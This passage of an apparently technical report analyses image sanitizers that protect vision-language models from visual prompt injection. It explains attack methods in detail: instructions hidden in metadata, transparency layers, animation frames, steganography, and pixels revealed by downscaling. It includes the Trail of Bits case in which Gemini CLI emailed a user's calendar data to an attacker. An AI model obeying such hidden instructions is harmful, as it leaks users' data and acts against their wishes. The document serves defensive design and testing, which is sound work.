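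Liu and Li's result also implies that, in theory, choosing secretly among a few sanitizer settings hinders an ideal hider very little. When the reader knows only that the sanitizer belongs to a certain set, Liu and Li multiply the bound by the number of members needed to approximate every sanitizer in the set. For a service that chose secretly among 100 distinct settings, that number would be 100. The hider could make up for this with about 7 more bits of margin, since 2⁷ = 128, provided the margin holds under every setting.

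Their theorem shows what a hider can achieve, but a better scheme may exist. A defender can therefore use it to show that a sanitizer is too weak, but not to prove that one is strong enough.

### When the attacker doesn't need to hide

All the capacities in the table assume that $D_1$ is 4, which makes sense for changes that a user mustn't see. If no person will look at the image, the attacker can paint pixels solid black or white. Starting from middle gray, that is a change of about 127 levels, so $D_1$ is about 16,000. With noise of 60 gray levels, the formula then gives a capacity of up to 1.2 million bits for the same image that could carry only 800 bits invisibly. The true figure is somewhat lower because a pixel can't go beyond black or white. Wang and Moulin note that once $D_1$ permits the largest possible change, the original picture plays no role.

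A second limit, which doesn't depend on $D_1$, comes from the number of different outputs a sanitizer can produce. If it can produce only $N$, it can pass at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For example, a sanitizer that reduces every upload to 16 × 16 pixels with 8 gray levels outputs 256 pixels of 3 bits each, so it can pass at most 768 bits, or 96 characters at 8 bits each.

A reader can't tell two identical pictures apart, so 2⁷⁶⁸ possible pictures can convey at most 2⁷⁶⁸ different messages. This proof requires no assumptions about noise, keys, the visibility of the changes or the model. The limit also applies to a single image. If the attacker picks a 778-bit message at random, the reader has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of recovering it.

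A detector can lower the limit further by ruling out some outputs. Harmsen and Pearlman treat capacity as a joint property of the channel and the detector. In one of their examples, the sender transmits zeros and ones, and the detector rejects any series with more ones than zeros. Of the 16 possible series of four, 11 pass, so the sender can convey about 3.5 bits instead of 4. The same reasoning would apply to a thumbnail that has to pass as a photograph, but no one knows how to count the thumbnails that would pass.

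Counting outputs gives a very high limit once the picture is detailed enough for most uses. The sanitizer for sorting holiday photographs shrinks them to 224 × 168 pixels. At 24 bits of color per pixel, those 37,632 pixels can hold about 900,000 bits, enough for more than 110,000 characters. This method gives a useful limit only if the sanitizer passes on a tiny picture or no picture at all, for example only a few fixed fields.

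### Messages in the meaning

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) extends Moulin and O'Sullivan's game from signals to their meanings. It groups signals that mean the same thing into "synonymous classes," and the reader in its model recovers only the class.

The postal censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" illustrates the calculation. If a sender can choose among "dead", "deceased", "alive" and "living", the choice carries 2 bits. A censor who swaps synonyms at will destroys the bit carried by the wording. The other bit is whether the person is dead or alive, which the censor can't remove without falsifying the telegram.

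Huo and Xiang set four limits. The first two restrict how far the hider may change the signal and its meaning, and the other two do the same for the party trying to destroy the message. The capacity formula keeps its shape, with meanings (marked by a tilde) in place of signals:

$$C^s = \max_Q \min_A \big( I(\tilde U; \tilde Y \mid K) - I(\tilde U; \tilde S \mid K) \big)$$

Here $Q$ is the hider's strategy and $A$ is the other side's. Huo and Xiang show that a hider doesn't always gain by hiding information in meanings instead of pixels. Grouping signals into classes leaves fewer choices, as it did with the four words. When they compare the two capacities without allowing any change of meaning, the semantic capacity never exceeds the classical one.

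The important limit on a sanitizer is how much it may change the meaning. If it may not change the meaning at all, it can only replace a signal with another from the same class, so everything the hider encoded in the choice of class survives, as in a supraliminal channel.

The model limits how far the hider may change the original's meaning, but someone who adds a sentence to a receipt has no such limit. The model also requires a complete list of synonymous classes, which can be written for four words but not for photographs, so the formula gives no number for a real sanitizer.

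### How much text a model reads

The capacity calculation assumes an ideal decoder that has the hider's code. Vision-language models decode most codes poorly. A model can't use the 28,000 bits in the noisy megapixel image unless it has learned the pattern, and the universal perturbations in *VisInject* rarely controlled the answer. Ordinary writing is an exception because models have already learned to read it.

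*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) measured how much text fits into an image token. The researchers built a document-reading model that can use different numbers of image tokens, and tested it on 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each (a text token is a word or part of one). The table shows how accurately the model transcribed the pages, with the number of text tokens per image token in brackets.

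| Text tokens on the page | 100 image tokens (640 × 640 pixels) | 64 image tokens (512 × 512 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 98.5% (6.7) | 96.5% (10.5) |
| 900–1,000 | 96.8% (9.7) | 85.9% (15.1) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 87.1% (12.6) | 59.1% (19.7) |

The model read nearly all the text when there were up to about ten text tokens per image token. Its vocabulary has about 129,000 entries, so a text token carries at most 17 bits, and a page of 950 tokens carries at most about 16,000 bits. Counting the possible color images of 640 × 640 pixels gives a limit of 9.8 million bits, about 600 times as much.

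That gap doesn't help a defender, because an instruction is short. At ten text tokens per image token, an instruction of 25 text tokens fits in three image tokens, while the A4 scan sent to Claude's standard tier takes up about 1,550.

Newer models also read text in images more accurately. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) reports an average edit distance of 0.100 on a standard set of documents, down from 0.129 for the first version, with slightly fewer image tokens. Edit distance is the share of characters one would have to change to correct the transcript. A sanitizer that barely stops a current model from reading hidden text may fail against its successor.

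Models partly guess the text they appear to read. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-OCR pages of random letters. With 64, 100 and 256 image tokens, its accuracy was 20%, 42% and 62%, compared with 88%, 95% and 98% on ordinary text rendered as images. When they scrambled "already" into "ayreadl", the model wrote "already". An injected instruction consists of ordinary words, so the model may restore letters that the sanitizer has damaged. Tests on random strings will therefore overestimate how well a sanitizer works.

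In *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a page can hold so much text that the model fails to read any of it. As they added text to an image while keeping the number of image tokens fixed, DeepSeek-OCR's reading was nearly perfect at first, then became unstable, then collapsed. To check whether the letters had become too small, they pasted short texts (under 5,000 characters) and long ones (over 15,000) onto blank canvases of the same size, so that all the letters were equally small. The model still read the short texts better, so the total amount of text caused the collapse. An attacker's sentence on an otherwise empty picture is far below that limit.

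Tests in the unstable phase can make a sanitizer look more effective than it is. Zhuang and colleagues took images that the model had misread and moved the text by up to 16 pixels. For nearly all of the images in the unstable phase, at least one position brought the edit distance below 0.05. Whether the model can read the text depends on where the borders between image patches cut the letters. So even if a sanitizer seems to have made a sentence unreadable, an attacker may only need to move it slightly to make it readable again.

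Vohra and Xu measured the smallest letters that seven current models can read, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. They printed random five-character codes on a plain background and recorded the letter height at which each model read half of the codes exactly right. On a 1024 × 768 pixel image, that height was 6 pixels or less for every model. On an 8000 × 6000 pixel image, which most services shrink, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12 pixels high. For Gemini, the number of image tokens was a poor guide to the smallest letters it could read, which were 0.15 of a token high on the smallest image and 0.06 on the largest.

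These results change the conclusion about the photo sorter, which can't rely on shrinking alone to remove the text on a distant sign. It shrinks the sign's letters from 90 pixels to 5, which is within the range where models read half of the random codes, and real words are probably easier to read.

The 283 bits calculated for the thumbnail have little to do with how much visible text it can hold. If letters are 6 pixels high and 6 wide, with lines 10 pixels apart, a 100 × 100 pixel image has room for 160 characters, whereas 283 bits would encode only 35 at 8 bits each. Vohra and Xu didn't test images that small, but a service has no reason to shrink them further.

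### When a fraction of a bit is enough

Even a small capacity leaves room for harm, because the data-processing inequality limits how many different things an attacker can make the model do but not how harmful each one is. One bit is enough to determine whether a model recommends buying or selling a stock. Choosing one of 16 tool calls and one of 1,000 contacts to send something to takes 14 bits. A 20-character web address takes at most 160 bits, and the page at that address can hold instructions of any length.

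A reader might hope that a low enough capacity would at least force a low attack success rate. It would, but the capacity has to be remarkably low. Suppose that an attack image triggers a harmful tool call in 15% of attempts and a harmless image never does. Someone who used these two images to send a signal would have a channel with a capacity of

$$\log_2\!\left(1 + 0.15 \times 0.85^{\,0.85/0.15}\right) \approx 0.084 \text{ bits}$$

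An attack can thus succeed 15% of the time against a sanitizer that lets through less than a tenth of a bit per image. To guarantee a success rate below 1% by limiting capacity alone, the builder would have to keep it under about 0.005 bits per image. No useful sanitizer can do this, because the user's own picture has to pass through the same channel, and distinguishing just five kinds of holiday photograph takes up to 2.3 bits.

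## Rebuilding the file and destroying covert data

A sanitizer has to preserve the user's picture but can discard the rest of the uploaded file. Security software does this through content disarm and reconstruction (CDR), which extracts the useful content from every incoming file and builds a new file from it. MITRE's *Content Rebuild*, an entry in a catalog of cyber defenses, defines the aim as a file that follows its format's specification and has no unreferenced components. CDR resembles traffic normalization, except that it discards most fields instead of correcting them.

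### Building the new file

The first step is to decode the image in an isolated process, because a malformed file may exploit a flaw in the decoder. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, recommend this for their rebuilding tool, ImSan, which uses the Python image library Pillow. Pillow had two reported vulnerabilities in 2022. The isolated process needs no network access, and it should reject files that fail to decode or have an implausible declared size. Belkind, Dubin and Dvir (2023), in *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction*, accept only images of 1 to 30 million pixels.

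The sanitizer then copies only the pixels, but it has to apply two metadata fields before discarding them. One is the orientation tag, which phones often add to a photo stored sideways so that viewers rotate it. If the sanitizer drops the tag without rotating the pixels, a receipt may reach the model on its side, and models read rotated text less reliably. The other field is the color profile, which defines the colors that the pixel values represent. The sanitizer should convert the image to a standard color space and then drop the profile. OPSWAT's *Deep CDR™ Technology Support for Image Files*, a vendor's page, lists profile removal as a protection against known software vulnerabilities, so the conversion, which has to read the profile, should also run in the isolated process.

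Next, the sanitizer merges any transparency into a solid background and reduces an animation to one frame. Finally, it writes the pixels to a new file. PNG preserves the decoded values exactly, which suits faded receipts, while JPEG changes them slightly.

The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) describes a gentler alternative for JPEGs, in which software cuts selected metadata segments out of the file and leaves the compressed picture untouched. But the software has to recognize every kind of segment worth cutting, and newer JPEG metadata can include whole embedded files and images. A sanitizer that rebuilds the file from its pixels can leave metadata out without recognizing it.

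Rebuilding works very well against ordinary malware. Belkind and colleagues tested it on 1,805 infected JPEGs. Their software rejected 213 as corrupt or too large and rebuilt the other 1,592. VirusTotal, which runs files through many malware scanners, detected nothing in the rebuilt files. Resizing or filtering the pixels removed none of the malware by itself, because the malware was elsewhere in the file.

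### How the discarded parts could reach a model

| Part of the file | Route to the model | What the sanitizer does |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as a caption | A tool that lists or decodes the fields | Applies orientation and color, then discards the rest |
| Embedded thumbnail | Software that sends the thumbnail as a quick preview | Discards it |
| Data after the end of the image | A tool that searches the file for text or opens it as another format | Doesn't copy it |
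| Transparency | Direct, if the service ignores the transparency values | Blends the image with the background the user sees |
| Further frames | Direct for the first frame; the others need software that extracts them | Keeps one frame |

The first three parts have no effect until another program opens the file. *Agentic AI Defense* tested this route with a company logo in an e-mail signature. The attackers hid instructions in the logo's metadata or pixels, and the agent summarizing the inbox had a tool that decoded them. Without a defense, every attack made the agent leak secrets. A keyword scanner still let 62.5% of the attacks through, so a text filter is a weak safeguard even after the instructions have been decoded into text.

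According to the same paper, organizations usually apply CDR to attachments but not to pictures embedded in the message, and CDR doesn't reliably strip metadata. The researchers didn't test any CDR software, and the results of Belkind and colleagues contradict the claim about metadata. The claim about embedded pictures matters more to a builder, because a sanitizer protects an agent only if every image, including logos in e-mails and pictures inside documents, passes through it before any tool can open the original.

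Appended data can also make one file valid in two formats. Koch and colleagues call this a polyglot. An attacker can add the second file after the end of the first, or place it in a comment or padding area. In one attack the researchers describe, a victim opens and digitally signs a PDF of a bank transfer that is also a TIFF image of a much larger transfer. The attacker changes only the file's extension, so the signature remains valid, and the bank's software opens the larger transfer. An AI agent could be misled in the same way if its tools read the file in a different format from the user's viewer. The researchers checked a random sample of 392 polyglots by hand and found that ImSan had removed the second file from all of them.

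### Transparency and animation

Rebuilding doesn't automatically resolve a conflict between two pictures when both are part of the image itself. A PNG can store an opacity value, called alpha, for each pixel. If $c$ is the stored gray level, $b$ the background and $\alpha$ the opacity from 0 to 1, a viewer displays

$$\alpha c + (1-\alpha)b$$

For example, a pixel with a stored level of 100 and an opacity of 0.2 appears nearly white (224) on a white page and nearly black (20) in an app with a dark theme. A program that ignores opacity reads the pixel as 100. The stored colors can therefore form one picture while the opacity values form another, which appears only against a background.

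In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) used this difference to show people one object and image-recognition models another, and they report a 100% success rate with no need to query the target first. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) found that a broad range of vision systems either ignored the opacity values or flattened them. Vision-language models were affected too. In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), a person saw a rising stock chart, but the February 2024 version of GPT-4 Vision described a falling one. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the method to video.

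A sanitizer that copies only the red, green and blue values would make this attack work even on a service that handles transparency correctly, because it discards the picture the user saw and gives the model the hidden one. It should first flatten the image by blending it with a background. No single background is right for everyone, since the attack on human viewers depends on a light theme. The application should therefore flatten the image before displaying it and show the user the same copy that it sends to the model. Flattening also destroys data stored in the opacity values, such as the browser script that *Favicon Trojans* (2025) hid in a website icon.

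Claude receives only the first frame of an animation, so an attacker can put text there and set the GIF to switch after a hundredth of a second to a harmless frame that stays on screen. A sanitizer that always keeps the first frame would pass the text on. It could instead keep the frame displayed longest, or the application could show the user the selected frame. The pages of a multi-page TIFF are separate content, so the sanitizer can rebuild each as its own image.

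### Scrambling data in the pixels

After these steps the new file contains a single picture, but its pixels may still hide data that a suitable program can extract. Whether rewriting the file destroys that data depends on the format. In *Towards Eliminating Steganographic Communication*, Whitehead tested 26 publicly available steganography programs and found that loading and saving an uncompressed image left the message intact, while JPEG compression destroyed some messages.

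Whitehead's sanitizer went further and collected the bits in all the known hiding places, such as the lowest bit of each color value and the coefficients that JPEG uses to store fine detail. It encrypted them with a random key and put the result back. Encryption changed fewer bits than flipping all of them would have, but the receiver could have undone a flip by flipping them back. The sanitizer had three levels of distortion. The first defeated most of the 26 programs and the second defeated all of them. None of the levels visibly damaged the images. The sanitizer processed a two-megapixel image in less than half a second.

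Whitehead acknowledges that someone who finds a new hiding place can use it until the sanitizer's list is updated. Morley demonstrates the problem in *Smudging the invisible ink*, a study by the CDR vendor Glasswall. Overwriting the lowest bit of each color value stopped every method that hid data in that bit but none that hid it elsewhere. Converting each image to JPEG at quality 95 and back changed values throughout the picture and broke every method tested on a set of 42 images.

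Pictures with a limited palette can also hide a message in the order of the colors. A palette of 256 colors can hold up to 1,684 bits this way. The sanitizer can shuffle the colors and update the pixels to match, which leaves the picture unchanged. Morley advises also changing the colors slightly, since a receiver could otherwise sort them by brightness to recover an agreed order.

Belkind and colleagues combine several changes in case one fails. Their sanitizer shrinks the picture to 97% and enlarges it again, blurs and sharpens it, and converts it from JPEG to PNG and back. In every image, it destroyed the messages hidden by three steganography tools, while introducing a typical error of about 6 gray levels per pixel. The researchers then wrote their own tool, which repeats each piece of data across an 8 × 8 pixel block. Its messages survived resizing alone, even to half size, but not the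 full procedure.

### Regenerating the picture

Some newer hiding methods use neural networks to spread a secret across the whole picture. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (Robinette, Moyer and Johnson, 2023) counters them with DM-SUDS, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. DM-SUDS adds a large amount of noise to the picture, then has the model estimate the picture without the noise. Other researchers use the same procedure to remove perturbations from images. The model doesn't need examples of the hiding method.

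In these tests, the secret was also a picture. The researchers measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, and counted a success only if the sanitized picture scored at least 0.95 against the original and the recovered secret scored at most 0.30 against the real one. On 1,000 pairs of 32 × 32 pixel images, DM-SUDS met both conditions on average for all three hiding methods. Plain noise met neither condition for the two neural methods. For one of them, the recovered secret still scored 0.50 and the visible picture scored only 0.90.

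DM-SUDS also passed with images of 128 × 128 pixels, although a secret hidden by a method designed to survive JPEG scored 0.30, exactly the limit. Each image took about two seconds. The amount of noise was critical, and fewer than half of the settings tested on the tiny images passed. Too little noise left a boat in the secret picture recognizable, while too much blurred the visible picture.

Frants and Agaian (2025), in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, tested a sanitizer against Pulsar, a harder target. Pulsar generates a new picture with the message already in it, so no unaltered original exists for comparison, and it adds error correction to repair some damage. The sanitizer, Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization (ADS), adds slight noise to a picture and calculates which small change would most mislead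 a denoising model about the original. It makes that change once, then denoises the result. A second version adjusts the red, green and blue values of each pixel together, which avoids colored speckles.

The table shows the results for 64 images of 256 × 256 pixels. The typical change is in gray levels out of 256, converted from the reported signal-to-noise ratio.

| Treatment | Messages that failed | Typical change per pixel | Time |
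|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0 | 0.3 ms |
| Slight noise and denoising only | 7.8% | 0.8 | 28 ms |
| Shrinking to 224 × 224 and back | 59.4% | 3.9 | 2.0 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 1.7 | 1.8 ms |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 3.4 | 1.7 ms |
| Stronger blur | 100% | 7.7 | 2.1 ms |
| ADS | 100% | 1.6 | 83 ms |
| ADS with coupled colors | 98.4% | 1.2 | 83 ms |

ADS damaged the picture less than any other treatment that stopped nearly all the messages. But Frants and Agaian gave it the same denoising model that Pulsar used to generate the pictures, an advantage a defender might not have against an unknown attacker. They also counted a message as readable if up to 48% of its bits were wrong, even though random guessing gets about 50% wrong. The failure rates for the milder treatments are therefore more useful for ranking those treatments than for measuring how many usable messages got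 through.

For a sanitizer in front of a vision-language model, JPEG at quality 70 looks like the better choice. It was as effective as the strongest version of ADS and about 50 times as fast, and a change of 3 or 4 gray levels matters less to a model reading a receipt than to a photographer.

### Why a damaged instruction still works

These successes depend on covert data being fragile. A hidden message of 100 characters takes 800 bits. If the sanitizer has a 1% chance of flipping each bit and the message has no error correction, the chance that it arrives intact is $0.99^{800}$, or about 0.03%. If the sender encrypted or compressed the message, a few wrong bits can make much of it useless. The decoder may also fail before it outputs anything. In *Agentic AI Defense*, each hidden message begins with a marker and its length, and damage to either can stop the decoder.

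Printed text in an image can survive small pixel changes that destroy covert data. Each letter covers dozens or hundreds of pixels, and black type on white paper differs from its background by up to 255 gray levels, so a change of 6 levels per pixel barely affects it. One of the tools that Belkind and colleagues tested hid data in the highest bit of each color value, which changes the value by 128. Resizing the picture to 97% and back destroyed the message every time, because the program needed the right bit at the right position. Lettering with the same contrast would still be easy to read after that resizing.

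The model can also repair text that the sanitizer damages, as DeepSeek-OCR did when it restored "already" from scrambled letters. Developers rely on this tolerance in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends a higher resolution setting for handwriting and low-contrast scans, which are often harder to read than a printed sentence after mild compression.

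Watermarks show that even hidden data can survive scrambling if it is short and repeated. Whitehead, who wanted to preserve watermarks, tested five watermarking programs. Four of the marks survived the first level of scrambling, three survived the second, and two survived the third. The second level had defeated all 26 steganography programs. An instruction for a model can be just as short, and the attacker can print it several times.

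Tests of covert data can also overstate the protection when a language model reads the recovered text. Morley counted a treatment as successful if the recovered phrase no longer matched the original. But if 1% of the bits in unencrypted text are wrong, only about 8% of the characters change, and a model could probably still understand the phrase if a tool passed it on. A better test would be to give the damaged output to the model and check whether it follows the instruction.

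Better steganography sanitizers offer no more protection against instructions in visible text, because their designers try to preserve everything a person can see. By the standard Robinette and colleagues set for DM-SUDS, a sanitizer would be judged worse for blurring a legible sentence addressed to the model.

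## Resizing the image without revealing hidden text

The rebuilt file contains a single picture, but that picture may be larger than the model accepts. If the sanitizer doesn't shrink it, the AI service probably will, and shrinking can produce words that no one could see in the upload.

### How shrinking can create a new picture

Software shrinks a picture by sampling it, which means picking evenly spaced positions in the original and calculating one new pixel from the original pixels at or near each position. Sampling works well for large shapes but can fail on fine patterns. Suppose a row of pixels repeats the sequence white, white, white, black, and the software keeps every fourth pixel. The new row is either all white or all black, depending on where the software starts. Both results are wrong, because the original row looks light gray from a distance.

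This error is called aliasing: a pattern too fine for the samples turns into a different, coarser one. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the condition for avoiding it:

$$f_T \ge 2 f_{\max}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the highest frequency in the picture, meaning how often its finest wave repeats, and $f_T$ is how often the software samples the picture. A smooth wave that repeats every four pixels needs a sample at least every two pixels.

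Aliasing usually happens by accident, such as when a finely striped shirt shows wavy bands in a photo. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker causes it on purpose by working out which pixels the software will sample and writing a second picture into them. The attacker must know the final size and the filter, which is the rule for calculating each new pixel, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

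### How much of the original each filter uses

Suppose software shrinks an image from 2048 × 2048 pixels to 512 × 512. Each new pixel replaces a 4 × 4 block of 16 original pixels.

Nearest-neighbor sampling copies one pixel from each 16-pixel block and ignores the rest, so 6.25% of the pixels determine the whole output. If an attacker makes the sampled pixel black (0) in an otherwise white (255) block, the output pixel is black, although the block's average brightness has only fallen to 239.

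Area averaging weights all 16 pixels equally, so the same change produces a new pixel of 239, which is nearly white. To make the new pixel black, the attacker would have to blacken the whole block, which anyone looking at the original would see. Even darkening it by 100 levels takes changes totaling 1,600 levels across the block, such as darkening half of the pixels by 200 levels each.

Two other common filters lie between these extremes. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper bound on the share $r$ of original pixels that a filter uses:

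$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h \, \sigma_v}{\beta_h \, \beta_v}$$

Here $\beta$ is the reduction factor and $\sigma$ is the width of the filter in original pixels, each measured horizontally and vertically. A basic bilinear filter is 2 pixels wide and a basic bicubic filter is 4. The table gives the results for a fourfold reduction. The last column lists the weights for samples that fall midway between pixels, using a common version of the bicubic filter.

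| Filter | Pixels used per block | Weight of the most important pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 1 of 16 | One pixel has 100% |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 4 of 16 | The middle four have 100% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 16 of 16, unequally | The middle four have about 140%, the outer twelve about −40% |
| Area averaging | 16 of 16, equally | Any four have 25% |

The bicubic filter uses every pixel in the block and subtracts some of the outer ones to keep edges sharp. An attacker who controls the middle four pixels still controls the result.

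The attacker can improve the odds by uploading a larger picture, because some resizing methods then use a smaller share of its pixels. When each side shrinks eightfold, nearest-neighbor sampling uses 1 pixel in 64 and the fixed bilinear filter uses 4 in 64.

Image libraries can implement a filter of the same name differently. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries and found that OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear filter 2 pixels wide at any reduction. Pillow widened it in proportion to the reduction, to 8 pixels wide at fourfold, so it used every pixel in the original. They examined versions from around 2019, so a builder should check the version in use.

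### Attacks on image classifiers

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack against classifiers, which name the object in a picture. In one example, a 672 × 224 pixel picture of a sheep turned into a wolf when software shrank it to 224 × 224. Baidu's commercial classifier labeled one of the sheep pictures a gray wolf with 94% confidence. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Tencent. None of the four services disclosed the filter or final size it used for resizing, but the researchers worked out both with only about 150 test images, so keeping these details secret gives little protection.

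Xiao and colleagues suggested accepting only images that are already the right size, though they thought this impractical for services that take uploads from the public. They also suggested deleting random rows or columns before shrinking the image, and comparing its distribution of brightness before and after shrinking. In the sheep example, the two distributions had a similarity of 0.50 for the attack image and 0.96 for an ordinary one.

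Quiring and colleagues found that the attack works because resizing uses some pixels more than others. They tested defenses against it, including against attackers who knew the defense. They also asked 36 people to name what they saw in attack images. The participants missed the hidden object in most images designed for OpenCV or TensorFlow and a reduction of more than fivefold, but they always noticed it in images designed for Pillow's bilinear or bicubic filter.

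Area averaging resisted the attack well. The researchers could make it output any picture they wanted, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the hidden picture became visible every time. They had to change about half of the pixels in most images, and 28% even in the best cases for an attacker.

They also designed a filter that repairs an image before a vulnerable scaling step. It replaces each pixel the scaler will read with the median of the surrounding pixels that the scaler won't read. A few extreme values barely affect a median, so an attacker has to change about half of the surrounding pixels. With this repair, the classifier gave its original label for at least 99.6% of the attack images and about 99% of unaltered ones.

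*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) likewise concluded that such attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some platforms are vulnerable by default. This seems right for classifiers, but a hidden instruction may need less contrast than a hidden picture of a wolf. In the white block example, area averaging leaves the attacker's black letters 16 levels darker than the page, and Nagaraja and colleagues got a model to follow text in a color close to its background. The median repair would remove the attacker's scattered pixels completely, though it could also erase thin strokes on a receipt.

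### The 2025 demonstration

Developers of AI products had not widely adopted these defenses by August 2025, when Trail of Bits used image scaling for prompt injection. The security firm made the attack work on six Google and third-party products or interfaces:

- Gemini CLI, a command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through another command-line tool
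- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

In the main example, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture that looked harmless. When the service shrank it, a written instruction appeared, and the model emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user couldn't have noticed the text, because the program showed no preview. Vertex AI Studio showed a preview, but of the full-size upload rather than the smaller copy the model received.

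The theft also depended on a permissive setting. Gemini CLI reached the calendar through a connector from the automation company Zapier. The connector's default configuration marked it as trusted, so Gemini CLI ran its tools without asking the user. According to the investor news site AllMind AI, Google replied that this was not a vulnerability in its product's default configuration, because a user had to turn off safeguards. That is a fair point about the stolen calendar data, but even with the safeguards on, resizing would still have given the model text the user couldn't see.

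Before attacking each product, the researchers sent it test images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges. They identified the resizing filter, and often the software library, from the distortions in the resized images. A defender can use the same test patterns to find out what an undocumented service does to an image.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not shrinking them. It advises against looking for the least vulnerable filter, since attacks aren't limited to the three filters it tested. If a product has to shrink images, the user should see the version the model receives, even in command-line tools. The firm considers confirmation of sensitive tool calls a stronger defense than either of these measures.

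### Tests on newer systems

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) automated the attack by repeatedly changing an image based on the model's answers. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, their two search methods succeeded in 87 and 91 of 100 trials, with about 12 to 16 queries per trial. The success rate was between 86% and 92% for all the filters they tried.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers tested only 20 images and one model, and the abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5%. Their success rate also has the same values as their rate of manipulated decisions, which counts any unintended classification or response, so it is unclear how often the model carried out a particular instruction. The average change to the images was equivalent to about 18 to 22 gray levels per pixel, which many people would notice on a smooth background, although the researchers call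 the changes imperceptible.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* describes a more careful test, which used 300 generated pictures with text hidden in their textures. An attack counted as successful if the model didn't report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after the picture was shrunk. The table shows the average for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

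| Size after shrinking | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack works mainly when the image is shrunk a lot, and agents that read the hidden text rarely acted on it. When the researchers put the images on web pages, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and those running on GPT-4o in 30%, but they took a related action in only about 4%.

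In a separate test on the open model Qwen2.5-VL, area averaging barely affected this attack, lowering its success rate from 68% to 67%. Median filtering and a mild blur had the same effect, and JPEG compression followed by area averaging left the rate at 69%.

Shrinking an image can reveal hidden text because averaging pixels smooths out the texture that hides it. Suppose the pixels of a texture typically vary by 40 gray levels, and the area inside each letter is on average 15 levels darker than its surroundings. At full size, the texture hides the letters. Shrinking the image eightfold in each dimension averages 64 pixels at a time. If neighboring pixels vary independently, this lowers the random variation to 40/8 = 5 levels, while the letters remain 15 levels darker and become visible. This doesn't involve aliasing, so a better filter can't prevent it.

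Comparing what a model could read at different sizes did help. The researchers' detector, ScaleGuard, reads the picture once at 512 pixels and nine more times at three smaller sizes with three filters each, which adds ten readings to every upload. It rejects the picture if text that was absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. This reduced the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 harmless pictures. Against attackers who had trained on examples that evaded ScaleGuard, the rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%.

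### A procedure for resizing

The builder first has to know how much the chosen service would shrink an image. The table applies the documented rules to a 6000 × 6000 pixel upload.

| Service and setting | Size the model receives | Reduction per side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1092 × 1092 | 5.5 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1932 × 1932 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | None, because the service rejects the image | – |
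| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1600 × 1600 | 3.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 512 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o, "high" | 768 × 768 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | Not documented in pixels | Unknown |

**The sanitizer should reject images far larger than users need**, since a larger original gives the attacker more pixels that a narrow filter will skip. A limit of 4032 pixels on the longer side would allow the phone photos from the earlier example. The standard Claude tier would receive them at 1269 × 952, about 3.2 times smaller on each side.

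The sanitizer should shrink the image once, with an averaging filter. Area averaging is the simplest choice. The code should name the filter explicitly because defaults differ between libraries. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, Pillow used nearest-neighbor sampling by default.

A sanitizer should output each image at the exact size the model will receive, because the service will shrink a larger image again with a filter the builder didn't choose. Anthropic publishes code that calculates the final dimensions, and its API has an optional setting that rejects an oversized image instead of shrinking it. Anthropic offers this setting to keep pixel coordinates accurate, but it is just as useful for security because it turns an unnoticed second resizing into an error. This matters most when an application switches models, since the new one may have a smaller limit. The setting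 doesn't cover PDF pages, which Anthropic converts to images at a size the developer can't control, so a sanitizer should convert those pages itself.

At GPT-6 Astra's default setting, OpenAI shrinks only images with a side longer than 65,535 pixels, and rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The developer should avoid the "low" setting for images that haven't already been shrunk to fit its size limit.

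An exact match is harder to guarantee with Gemini. Google's *Image understanding* describes cutting images with a side longer than 384 pixels into tiles, so a 960 × 540 image gets six. Its *Media resolution* guide instead gives a number of tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4. Neither guide specifies the resizing filter. The builder can investigate the resizing with test patterns, but Google could change the process at any time.

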